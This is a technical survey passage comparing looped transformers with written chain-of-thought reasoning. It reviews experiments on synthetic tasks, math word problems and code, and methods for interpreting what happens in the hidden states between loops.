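Edit distance shows no such sharp jump. Filling in the table one anti-diagonal at a time takes 63 rounds for strings of 32 characters. The doubling method needs only about six, but it must track more than a million pairs of grid points, far more than these models could store. With eight one-layer loops, the model probably uses a shortcut that works for most of the test strings. Xu and Sato made 60% of the string pairs by randomly editing one string to produce the other, which may make the distance easier to estimate.

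### What each model was given

Xu and Sato apparently tested the two kinds of model on different problem sizes for arithmetic and edit distance. Their appendix lists the chain-of-thought results for both tasks at size 16, and the scores at 64 steps match those in the main table. The looped models therefore seem to have been tested at size 32. The difference matters most for edit distance, where chain-of-thought scores 94.8% and the looped model 90.7%, but chain-of-thought was given strings half as long. Computing the edit distance between those strings requires a table with only a quarter as many cells, so the higher score doesn't show that chain-of-thought is more accurate.

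On permutations and edit distance, the full written chain has one entry for each permutation or table cell, as in the theory. To test shorter chains, Xu and Sato used two methods and reported the better result:

- Uniform selection keeps evenly spaced tokens from the full chain and discards the rest.
- Stepwise internalization starts with the full chain and gradually removes tokens during training, so that the model can learn to do the missing work in its hidden states.

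With 32 steps on permutations, uniform selection stays at 0.8%, while stepwise internalization reaches 100%. So a low score can mean that the shortening method failed, even though a chain of that length could have worked.

The arithmetic result is especially hard to interpret for this reason. In theory, one written step per operation is enough, so an expression of size 16 should need far fewer than 64 tokens. Xu and Sato's chain instead repeats the whole expression after each simplification. For example, 2 · (0 + 1) / 2 becomes 2 · 1 / 2, then 2 / 2, then 1. Its length grows with the square of the expression's size, and keeping evenly spaced tokens from it leaves only fragments of expressions. A fairer test would use chains that contain only the result of each operation.

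The looped models also had help in training. On every task except edit distance, they trained on small inputs first and then on larger ones. For arithmetic and edit distance, Xu and Sato used a version of the block that can behave differently in each loop, because it made training more stable. On permutations, the looped model was trained to output the product up to every position, so its training targets contained the same intermediate results as a full chain of thought.

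The models also differed in attention. Every position in the looped models could attend to the whole input, while each position in the chain-of-thought models could attend only to itself and earlier ones. In the reachability task, the two vertices to be checked come at the end of the input, after the edges. The looped model can use them while processing the edges, but the chain-of-thought model has to process the edges before it reaches that pair. An experimenter could remove this difference by letting both models read the input with full attention.

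Xu and Sato chose flexible training to test what each method can express. Their results support the prediction that loops need fewer sequential rounds, especially on permutations, where the input sizes match and the best scores are perfect. The results are a less reliable measure of how many written steps chain-of-thought needs, since a better chain or training method might need fewer. The tables give only one score per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

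### Loops against deeper models

Saunshi and colleagues compared loops with additional layers instead of written steps. If a one-layer model runs 12 loops, it does as much arithmetic as an ordinary 12-layer model but has only a twelfth as many layer parameters. They tested this on three tasks:

- Addition of up to 32 three-digit numbers.
- A lookup task called p-hop. The model finds the previous occurrence of the last letter in a string and moves to the letter after it, then repeats this from the new letter. In "dcbaca", the first hop leads from the final a to c, and the second leads to b.
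- Synthetic school mathematics, in which the model works out the value of a variable from a list of equations, modulo 7.

The table shows the results for one-layer models on the hardest setting of each task.

| Model | Adding 32 numbers | 32 hops | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 0% | 25% | 14% |
| One layer, no loops | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped | 99.6% (12 loops) | 99.5% (6 loops) | 73.2% (8 loops) |
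| Separate layers, same total depth | 100.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

In each case, sharing the weights barely reduced accuracy. The p-hop result shows that six layers can be enough for 32 hops. A solver can join hops in pairs, just as it joins paths in a graph, so 32 hops take five rounds of doubling.

More distinct layers did not always help when the total depth stayed the same. When adding 32 numbers, a three-layer block looped four times got 96.6%, slightly less than the single layer looped 12 times. Without loops, the three-layer model got only 60.7%.

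The school mathematics result is weaker evidence, because neither model solved the task. The computation graphs have a depth of at most four. A single layer scored 52.3% with two loops, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. Doubling the loops from four to eight helped little, so something other than a lack of depth probably caused most of the remaining errors. We can't infer much from equal scores at such a plateau about how the two designs would compare on a task they could solve.

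None of these experiments includes a chain-of-thought model, so they show that looping can replace separate layers but not that it can replace written steps. The comparison with the unlooped one-layer model is also uneven, because the looped version does up to 12 times as much arithmetic.

Sharing weights can even be an advantage at equal depth. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and on questions that combine two facts, such as "who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" They kept 5% of the facts out of all two-fact questions in training and tested the models on questions that combined those facts. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to answer these questions, while an ordinary eight-layer model got none of them right, however long it trained.

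Where the facts are stored may explain this difference. An ordinary model has to look up the second fact in its later layers, but if it never needed that fact as a second step during training, it may have stored it only in the earlier ones. A looped model uses the same layers for both lookups. A chain-of-thought model might share this benefit of reusing weights, since it also runs the same layers again for each token it writes.

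### Inputs longer than those in training

A method that works on the training lengths may still fail on longer inputs. The looped model must stay reliable over more loops, and the chain-of-thought model over more written steps.

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on arithmetic modulo 23. Each input is a computation graph in which some variables have given values and equations determine the rest. The researchers trained the models on graphs of up to 32 variables and tested them on graphs of up to 128. They counted an answer as correct only if every variable had the right value.

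In one small example, four variables have the values 20, 2, 6 and 14. A layer-by-layer method reads these in the first loop. In the second, it computes 20 + 2 = 22, 2 + 6 = 8 and 6 · 14 = 15 (modulo 23). In the third, it computes 22 · 8 = 15 and 8 − 6 + 15 = 17. The chain-of-thought model instead computes the variables one by one. In the more detailed of two chain formats, it writes out each equation and the values in it before the result, which takes about 12 tokens for a sum of two variables.

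Altabaa and colleagues compared chain-of-thought with four looped designs:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | near-perfect up to 32 variables, then a rapid decline from about 40 |
| Loops trained only on final values | failed on all but small graphs |
| Loops with a target after every loop | better than chain-of-thought on large graphs, but with a slow decline |
| The same, with discrete states | a further large improvement |
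| The same, with training in self-correction | near-perfect up to 128 variables |

For the last three designs, the number of loops grew with the depth of the graph. After loop t, the training targets covered every variable that a layer-by-layer method could have computed by then. In the discrete versions, the model chose the most likely symbols at each position after every loop and started the next loop from their vectors, which removes small errors that would otherwise accumulate. For self-correction, Altabaa and colleagues occasionally replaced computed values with wrong ones during training, so the model learned to detect and repair mistakes.

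The best looped model therefore used two features of chain-of-thought, training on intermediate results and rounding them to discrete symbols, while still updating many positions at once. The looped model trained only on final values did much worse, which suggests that looping alone did not produce the good generalization. But that model also ran a fixed number of loops, so too little depth may explain part of its failure.

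The comparison with chain-of-thought was still uneven, because only the best looped model trained on deliberately corrupted values. Altabaa and colleagues did search over layers, widths and position encodings for all methods, and over chain formats for chain-of-thought. A chain-of-thought model could train similarly on texts that contain mistakes and then correct them, and this might help it on larger graphs.

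The strict scoring also makes small error rates look large. If a model gets each variable right with an independent probability of 99.5%, it solves 85% of graphs with 32 variables but only 53% of those with 128. Experimenters should therefore also report accuracy per variable, which shows whether the error rate rises on larger graphs or stays the same over more steps.

### Choosing the number of loops

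Longer tasks need more loops, but extra loops help only if the model has been trained to use them. Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer blocks to follow chains of up to 12 relations between 200 entities. A model trained with eight loops could follow chains of up to 19 relations when it ran for more loops at test time, while one trained with six reached only 14. A model trained with a random number of loops between two and eight for each batch also reached 19.

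Kohli and colleagues needed a separate experiment for this comparison because, in their main setup, a model moved on to longer chains only after reaching 95% accuracy on the current length. The eight-loop model trained on chains of up to 16 relations and then handled chains of up to 24, while the six-loop model trained on up to 13 and handled up to 17. Part of that gap came from the longer training examples. Experiments with such a curriculum should therefore repeat the comparison with the same training data for every model.

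Running too many loops made the predictions worse again, as it did for the graph-connectivity block of Yang and colleagues. Their theory makes it possible to estimate the useful range in advance. For the four-vertex training paths and 16-vertex test paths described earlier, their formulas give:

| Loops in training | Loops guaranteed to work in the test |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 6 to 10 |
| 4 | 6 to 27 |

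With two training loops, the upper end of the guaranteed range falls below the lower end, so no loop count is guaranteed to work. Loop counts outside the guaranteed range may still work, since the formulas only identify counts that are certain to. More training loops widen the range but can slow training if the initial weights are unfavourable.

For most tasks, no such formula is available, so Kohli and colleagues stopped the model when its prediction was confident and barely changed from one loop to the next. Checking only for small changes often stopped it too early, because the prediction could settle temporarily while still uncertain.

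### When a correct long answer proves little

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two looped designs on inputs of up to 12 tokens, using only final answers as targets. Both handled somewhat longer inputs but became unreliable at greater lengths, because their stored results degraded and the models rarely corrected their own errors. On some tasks, both could reach the right answer without consistently representing the intermediate results.

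One of the three tasks shows how this can happen. The model starts with a number and repeatedly applies the rule

new value = old value · x + 1 (modulo M),

with a different multiplier x at each step. If x is 0, the new value is 1, and everything before that step becomes irrelevant. Suppose M is 5 and the multipliers are random numbers from 0 to 4. The last 12 multipliers include at least one 0 about 93% of the time. A model that reads only the last 12 steps could therefore score at least 93% on inputs of any length. Permutations avoid this problem because they never erase the effect of earlier steps. Kohli and colleagues restricted their relations to permutations for this reason.

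In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025), looped attention did better than a single attention layer on longer sequences from a synthetic language. But longer sequences in this language also give the model more examples of the rule it has to follow, so length alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

### Signs of a bad comparison

Several warning signs should make a reader doubt a reported advantage for either method:

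- The study calls a method faster but reports only loops and tokens, without measured times or the number of layers in each round.
- The models face different input sizes, or a table mixes results for several sizes.
- The scores have no baseline. On sparse random graphs, for example, 80% may require nothing more than checking whether two vertices have any edges.
- Only one model trains on intermediate results, easier examples or corrected mistakes. The remedy is to give both models the same help, or to test each model with and without it.
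- The written chain contains much more than the task requires, or the experimenter shortened it in a way that removed necessary results.
- The looped model beats a shallow model with the same parameters, but the study includes no deeper model with the same amount of arithmetic.
- The study reports the best of many training runs for one method and a single run for the other.
- The experimenter chose the number of loops by looking at the test answers. A fair test fixes the number in advance, uses a stopping rule, or chooses it on separate examples.

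## Looped language models against written reasoning in mathematics and code

The experiments so far used tasks with known computation graphs, from which researchers could estimate roughly how many loops each task should take. Nobody has drawn such a graph for an ordinary word problem or a request to write a program. Researchers have tested looping on these problems in two ways. Some take a language model that writes out its reasoning and train it to loop over hidden states instead. Others build loops into the model and have it generate text as usual.

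### Replacing a written solution with blank positions

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, took the first approach with a method called LOTUS. Consider the question "Ann buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" A terse written solution has two steps, 4 · 6 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19. LOTUS handles the question as follows:

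- The model reads the question once and stores its keys and values.
- Six blocks of 25 blank positions follow the question, 150 in all. Each block stands for one step of the solution.
- The whole model runs over the 150 positions at once. It then adds its output at each position to that position's starting vector and runs again on the sum. After the first pass, it repeats this R = 6 times.
- The model writes the answer in the normal way, attending to the question and to the final hidden states of the 150 positions.

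Let E be the learned starting vectors and f one pass of the model, with access to the stored question. The loop is then

h(0) = f(E),  h(t) = f(E + h(t−1)) for t = 1, …, 6.

The model is trained to predict both the written solution and the final answer. After the last loop, each position must predict its own token of the written solution, using the model's ordinary output layer. In the example, the first position of block 1 must predict "4" and the first position of block 2 must predict "24".

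Predicting each token separately can give an incoherent solution if the tokens are then drawn independently. Suppose half the training solutions to similar problems start with 4 · 6 and half with 6 · 4. The model will then give 4 and 6 equal probability at each factor's position, and independent draws would produce 4 · 4 or 6 · 6 half the time. LOTUS avoids this problem because it never draws the tokens. The answer depends directly on the hidden states, which the model computes jointly, and training on the second target favors states that lead to the right answer.

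### Accuracy and thinking time

Fan and colleagues trained on 385,000 problems and tested on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The written chains of thought were terse solutions.

| Base model | No reasoning | Written chain | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
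| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

CODI and SIM-CoT are earlier methods that produce continuous thoughts one after another. CODI trains one hidden state to match the corresponding state in a model that writes its solution. SIM-CoT adds a second decoder during training that must reconstruct each written step from a single thought. Combining them matched written chain-of-thought in the smallest model but fell nine points behind it in the largest. KaVa, which refines its thoughts in parallel but has no direct token targets, also fell further behind as models grew, from 1.9 points to 5.8.

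LOTUS alone scores 1.5 points below written chain-of-thought at 3 billion parameters. Adding CODI's training target raises its score to 70.6%, within a point of written chain-of-thought.

On three other sets of word problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9% and the written chain 62.1%. This lead comes mostly from one set, SVAMP, where CODI + SIM-CoT also beat the written chain. On GSM-Hard, the most difficult of the three, the written chain scored higher than LOTUS, 17.0% to 16.0%.

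The time saved depended on how wordy the written solutions were. Fan and colleagues measured thinking time, which excludes reading the question and writing the answer, for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| | Terse solutions | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, written chain | 71.5% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy, LOTUS | 70.0% | 68.1% |
| Thinking time, written chain | 339 ms | 964 ms |
| Thinking time, LOTUS | 133 ms | 141 ms |
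| Speedup | 2.5 times | 6.9 times |

For terse solutions, the total time fell from 384 to 181 ms, a factor of 2.1.

Full sentences add many tokens to a solution but hardly any arithmetic. A written chain must produce the extra words one at a time, while LOTUS uses the same number of loops in both cases. Much of the larger speedup therefore comes from skipping words, not from doing the calculation more in parallel.

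The timings also support Xu and Sato's assumption that a loop and a written step take about the same time, at least for one user. When Fan and colleagues widened the workspace from 6 to 300 positions, thinking time rose only from 111 to 141 ms.

On a busy server, written chains could instead be faster than LOTUS. With 32 requests at once, each LOTUS pass would cover 4,800 positions, and six loops would take roughly as long on an H100 as writing 100 tokens per request. Judging by the timings, the written chains had roughly 20 tokens in the terse format and 60 in full sentences, so both would be faster.

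### Removing loops or supervision

Without the token targets, LOTUS still gets 63.3%, compared with 38.3% for a model that answers immediately. The targets add about seven points, so most of the improvement comes with the looped workspace, even when only the final answer guides training. Altabaa and colleagues' looped models failed on larger computation graphs when trained only on final answers, but the word problems given to LOTUS are much shorter.

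Accuracy also rose with the width of the workspace, from 49.7% for models trained with one position per step to 67.5% with five, and levelled off at 70.0% with 25.

The effect of the loops is harder to isolate because Fan and colleagues did not train a model without them. They trained separate models with two to six loops, and also ran the six-loop model for fewer or more than six loops.

| Loops | Trained with this number | Trained with six |
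|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 22.7% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | – | 69.3% |

The model trained with two loops does far worse than the six-loop model stopped after two, and worse than the model that doesn't reason at all. Too little depth can't explain this, since the six-loop model reaches 40% at the same depth. Training with few loops apparently went wrong, perhaps because predicting the target tokens required a full solution that the model could not yet compute. The second column therefore overstates how much computation the problems need, although the last column also shows steady gains up to five or six loops.

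These results are strong for short problems. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, which is why Fan and colleagues chose six blocks. For longer solutions, the model has to write the remaining steps as text. Training also requires a written solution for every problem, so LOTUS can shorten reasoning that people can already write down, but it doesn't provide a way to discover new reasoning. The largest model tested has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

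### A fast first token and a slow answer

Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to programming in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*. Their model, LLoCoT, starts from Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. A separate network compresses each written chain of thought in the training data into 64 vectors. LLoCoT learns to predict all 64 vectors from the question alone. It makes two passes over 64 workspace positions and feeds its first prediction into the second pass. It then samples the vectors from the predicted distribution and writes the program as ordinary text.

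The tests were HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and versions of both with more checks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Base model | 57.3 |
| Trained on answers only | 62.7 |
| Trained to write its reasoning | 63.2 |
| LLoCoT | 63.6 |

LLoCoT matches written reasoning, but a model trained to answer without reasoning nearly does too. Written reasoning adds only half a point to the average, so these tasks are a poor test of whether loops can replace it.

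More loops did not help either. In a simpler version that did not feed predictions back, one pass averaged 62.9%, three passes 63.2% and eight passes 61.7%. The tasks may need little computation beyond a single pass, or the model may not have learned to use the extra passes.

LLoCoT reached its first answer token about 36 times sooner than the model that wrote its reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, however, end-to-end throughput rose by only 9.2%. Both can be true because most of the time went into writing the program:

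| | Written reasoning | LLoCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first answer token | 3.17 s | 0.09 s |
| Writing the answer | 11.99 s | 11.38 s |
| Total | 15.16 s | 11.47 s |

Eliminating reasoning time alone would cut the total time by only 21%. The total fell by 24% because LLoCoT also spent slightly less time on its answers. The base model did no separate reasoning, but it wrote the longest outputs and took 22.59 seconds.

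Grau García and colleagues report 9.2% higher throughput for LLoCoT than for written reasoning, but they don't define throughput, and the result depends heavily on the definition. Their timings imply that LLoCoT completed 32% more requests in the same time but made only about 4% more passes through the model per second. It also did about 1.6 times as much arithmetic and used nearly twice the peak memory.

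The 36-fold reduction may matter most to a user waiting to see the first line of code, but total time is the better measure for a program that needs the finished answer.

The speedup could be larger for longer reasoning. If a model wrote 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer, reasoning would take about 95% of the time, and removing it could make the model roughly 20 times faster. But the chains that LLoCoT replaced took only about 80 passes on average, and it is unclear whether two passes over 64 vectors could replace thousands of written steps.

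### Pretraining with loops

Language models can also be trained with looping from the start. Saunshi and colleagues trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of general text and compared them with an ordinary 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters. The looped models did the same computation per token with at most half as many layers of weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Facts from memory | Questions about a text | Mathematics | Variable tracking |
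|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, only the middle four looped | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

In variable tracking, a model must give, for example, the value of d after "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". Both looped models beat the 24-layer model on this task. Even a four-layer model run six times scored 56.9%, although it recalled far fewer facts (6.7%). This matches Frey and colleagues' result, where looping beat extra layers on mathematics but not on commonsense questions.

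The mathematics results are less consistent. Running all 12 layers twice beat the 24-layer model by five points, but looping only the middle layers left the model a point behind. Saunshi and colleagues also report that looping closed 282% of the gap between the 12-layer and 24-layer models. The percentage is so large mainly because the gap was only 2.6 points.

Some of the reasoning gains from looping may come from having similar layers, so developers may be able to get them without looping. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards the same weights. Its mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and its recall of facts also improved slightly. Unlike looping, this method doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

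*Closing the Loop (2026)* gives a clearer comparison at current levels of training. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 69.1% on GSM8K. A looped model of the same size scored 60.7% with one loop, 76.5% with two, 81.6% with three and 83.3% with four. An ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters, which used the same inference compute as three loops, scored 82.8%.

At equal compute, the larger model matched or outperformed the looped model on all 12 benchmarks. It led mostly on knowledge and commonsense, by one to nine points. Looping therefore reduced the number of parameters here but did not improve performance for the same compute. The smaller size is most useful on a device with limited memory for weights.

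Two looped models from 2025 shaped much of this work. Huginn, by Geiping and co-authors, loops only its middle layers, starts the loop from random noise and varies the number of loops during training. Ouro, by Zhu and co-authors, receives the input only at the start, unlike Huginn, and learns when to stop looping. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) point out in *Solve the Loop* that training Huginn took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary model ten times its size, and that Ouro's accuracy falls when it runs more loops than it did in training.

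The model in *Closing the Loop* trained on 1/25 as many tokens as Ouro-1.4B and scored lower on every shared benchmark except GSM8K, where the test procedures differed. The amount of training data may therefore affect such a comparison more than the loop design does.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built a model that loops until its hidden states stop changing. A version with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion that had trained on twice as many tokens. But they found that the loop could be removed after training with little loss in performance, because the model's first guess had moved closer to the state that the loop would reach. In ordinary language modelling, then, a loop can improve a model by giving its other layers a training target, even if the finished model hardly needs the extra sequential steps. Removing the loop is much less likely to work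 for a task like tracking shuffles, where a model with too few layers does little better than guessing.

### Loops inside a written chain

A looped model can also write out its reasoning, as in Zhou and Lu's construction. In *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with chains of up to 32,000 tokens, far longer than those in the LOTUS and LLoCoT experiments. They converted existing models into looped ones by running the middle half of the layers several times, then fine-tuned them on mathematics and code. Three loops double the computation per token, and seven quadruple it.

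In most earlier designs, each loop passes on only its final result. In Zhao and colleagues' method, LoopRes, every looped layer can also draw on intermediate results from the previous loop. A form of attention decides how much weight each result gets. Its score for a result s is

q · k_s + q′ · k′_s,

where k_s depends on the content of the result and k′_s is a learned label for the layer group and loop that produced it. The labels help because successive loops produce similar content, which makes their results hard to tell apart.

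Restricting each layer to the previous loop also keeps layers from bypassing the later loops, which they tended to do when they could attend to all earlier ones. Without the restriction, a seven-loop model gave only 0.05% of the total weight to the path through all seven loops, so it barely used its extra depth.

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt several other loop designs on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained them on the same data. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

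| Design | Twice the compute | Four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro's design | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| Huginn's design | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| LoopRes | 55.8 | 57.8 |

The same model without loops scored 43.2, so Ouro's design gave no improvement. But in this test, loops were added to a finished model, whereas Zhu and co-authors trained Ouro with loops from the start.

LoopRes also helped larger models. On five harder benchmarks, doubling the compute raised the average score from 36.6 to 45.8 for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.9 to 51.5 for an 8-billion model, and from 55.1 to 60.6 for a 30-billion model. The looped 4-billion model beat the ordinary 8-billion model by about three points at roughly the same compute per token.

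This is a better result for looping than the one in *Closing the Loop*, where the larger model matched or beat the looped one. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, where a looped model's weaker memory for facts matters less. The way each loop uses earlier results may also contribute.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the reasoning limit from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, LoopRes reached higher scores than the ordinary model achieved at any limit. On long outputs, it also matched the ordinary model's scores with less total compute. Beyond a certain length, processing each token more was a better use of compute than writing more tokens. The gains from extra loops also levelled off, and three loops gave the best balance between score and compute.

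Combining looping with written reasoning can require too much memory. Nanbeige4.2-3B is a looped 3-billion-parameter model trained for agentic tasks, which often require long written reasoning. Looping doubles its peak attention memory, and *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that this ruled out such long reasoning on a computer with 32 GiB of memory.

### Which developers use loops

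Nanbeige's technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), confirms that the model passes its hidden states through the layers twice. The team compared different numbers of passes and found that two gave the best compromise between performance and training efficiency. It also compared converting an ordinary model into a looped one with training a looped model from scratch, and chose the latter.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer of much larger models, made the opposite choice for GLM-5.4 and added looping to a finished model. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, which summarizes the company's announcement, Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same compute. It therefore started from GLM-5, which has 750 billion parameters, and made a block of 28 layers run twice. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method raised training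 costs by about 10% and brought the largest improvements in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long texts. GLM-5.4 still tends to reason and check its work at length before it answers, which sometimes delays tasks.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the narrower claim that the computation graphs of the company's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. In his post, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) translates into Chinese, he does not say whether any of these models loop. A model could reach that depth by looping a few times or by adding layers. Either way, a twofold increase in depth is far too small to replace thousands of written steps on an inherently serial task.

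## Finding out what a loop has computed

A person can read a chain of thought, although the text may leave out some of the computation. A loop leaves only hidden states. A looped model that answers correctly after eight loops may have taken eight steps, joined partial results in pairs, or used a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs. Anyone who wants to run the model on longer inputs needs to know which method it used, because the number of loops needed depends on the method.

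Suppose the model has to output the combined effect of all the shuffles up to each position. Two possible methods leave different traces:

| After loop | Correct positions, adding one shuffle per loop | Correct positions, pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 2 | first 2 |
| 2 | first 3 | first 4 |
| 3 | first 4 | first 8 |
| 4 | first 5 | first 16 |

To see such a trace, researchers have to look at the hidden states between loops.

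### Turning hidden states into words

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state partway through the computation and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it on Huginn, the recurrent model of Geiping and co-authors. Huginn loops four layers and then applies two closing ones. Lu and colleagues gave it short calculations such as (9 + 8) · 2 and told it to answer immediately. With 16 loops, Huginn got 19% right. They then examined 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

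If the model calculated 2 · 3 + 1 step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should reach the top of the list before the final result, 7. Instead, both intermediate and final results rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. On most questions the two swapped ranks around loop 6, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

The results depended heavily on the decoding method. At the fourth looped layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships", but passing the same hidden state through the two closing layers before decoding it produced digits. At the first looped layer, only the logit lens produced digits. Either method may therefore miss intermediate results that are present. These calculations are also so short that Huginn might do both steps within one loop, and a reading taken once per loop would miss that.

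Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K's word problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and going up to 256 loops brought no further gain. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Huginn's loops did not replace written steps here, but we can infer little from these scores about what the loops computed.

The hidden states of LOTUS, which learns to predict a written solution at its blank positions, are much easier to read. Fan and colleagues found that the model's output layer ranked the correct solution token first 70.9% of the time and in the top five 85.8% of the time. Of the numbers that appear only in a different, equally valid solution, 15.3% ranked first at some position and 64.0% reached the top five at some position.

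The 64% figure comes from a lenient test, since 150 positions with five places each give a number 750 chances to appear. A comparison with random numbers is more informative. At the position where each number scored best, the model assigned the alternative numbers about 50 times as much probability as random ones (geometric mean). But a number that follows easily from the question might score well even if the model hasn't worked through the second solution.

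Most of this readability comes from the training target. In the version that Fan and colleagues trained on final answers alone, the correct solution token ranked first only 9.4% of the time. That version still solved most problems, so a looped model can reach the right answer with hidden states that its own output layer can barely decode. Training could also make a number readable in LOTUS without the answer depending on it. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

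### States that stop changing

Researchers can also measure how much the hidden states change from loop to loop, without translating them into words. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on GSM8K questions. After every loop, they measured how far each layer's output was from its output in the last loop. The distance soon became small in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping, but Ouro's outputs kept drifting.

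A fixed point is a state that another loop leaves unchanged. Each layer inside the block can settle at a different one. If the outputs of four layers settle at A, B, C and D, the model goes through those four states in order in every loop, which Blayney and colleagues call a cyclic fixed point. Attention settles too, because each layer applies the same weights to nearly the same input in every loop.

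In three of the four models, all except Huginn, each loop moved information between tokens in much the same pattern as a comparable ordinary transformer does across all its layers. One loop in these language models may therefore be closer to a fresh pass over the whole problem than to a single step of an algorithm.

When a model's state settles, extra loops are less likely to worsen its predictions. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which ρ set the fraction of the old state that carried over directly to the next loop. After four loops, 1/256 of a value carries over directly with ρ = 0.25, while all of it does with ρ = 1. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. Beyond 16 loops, predictions stayed equally good with ρ = 0.25 but got worse with ρ = 1.

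But a state can settle without containing a correct answer. Huginn's states settle quickly, yet without written reasoning it solved fewer than 5% of the word problems, even with 256 loops. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

Finishing early also hides the method. If a model finishes its work in loop 5 of 16, skipping loop 12 changes nothing, and loops 12 and 13 look alike, whatever happened in the first five. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* with 64 small looped models, whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from zero to perfect. In all 50 models that solved enough examples for the test, skipping a single loop never made a correct answer wrong, so the test could not separate models that did well on longer inputs from those that did badly.

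Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the loops before the state settles. For each position, they recorded the first loop after which the decoded output never changed. If this convergence time grows in proportion to the input length n, the method is step-by-step. If it grows like log n, the method is parallel, and if it stays flat, the model probably uses a shortcut.

### Swapping states between two questions

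*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) combined reading with intervention on a task whose intermediate results are all known. The input lists the links of a ring of 16 nodes in random order, and the model has to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. The model received no training signal about which nodes it should pass on the way.

To find these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a node from a hidden state. In a model that ran four layers eight times, the nodes of an eight-hop walk became readable in order, roughly one hop per loop. A model that ran eight layers four times fitted several hops into a loop. By contrast, in an ordinary 32-layer model that also learned the task, the intermediate nodes and the answer to four-hop questions all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

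The probes found these intermediate nodes in most training runs, while the logit lens showed every hop in only one run for each number of loops. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so Sesodia and colleagues tested the states by swapping them.

One experiment used two questions about the same ring with different starting nodes. Partway through the first question, it replaced the hidden states where the model writes its answer with those from the second question, then ran the remaining loops. In two of three models, a swap after the second loop or later always produced the second question's answer. In the third model, the swap had to come after loop 6 to have the same effect.

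The model clearly uses these states, but the swap doesn't show what they contain. A state copied after loop 2 might hold the node reached so far, or just the starting node. Copying a state from a question about a different ring can distinguish these possibilities. If the state holds the node reached so far, the model should continue from that node along its own ring's links. Only one of five models did so. The evidence for a step-by-step walk therefore comes more from the order in which nodes become readable than from the swaps.

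### The same weights, different steps

A looped transformer applies the same weights in every loop, but the computation it performs can vary. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained two-layer blocks on eight-hop walks and found that a single model could advance one node per loop on some inputs and two on others, and that it stayed at the answer once it got there.

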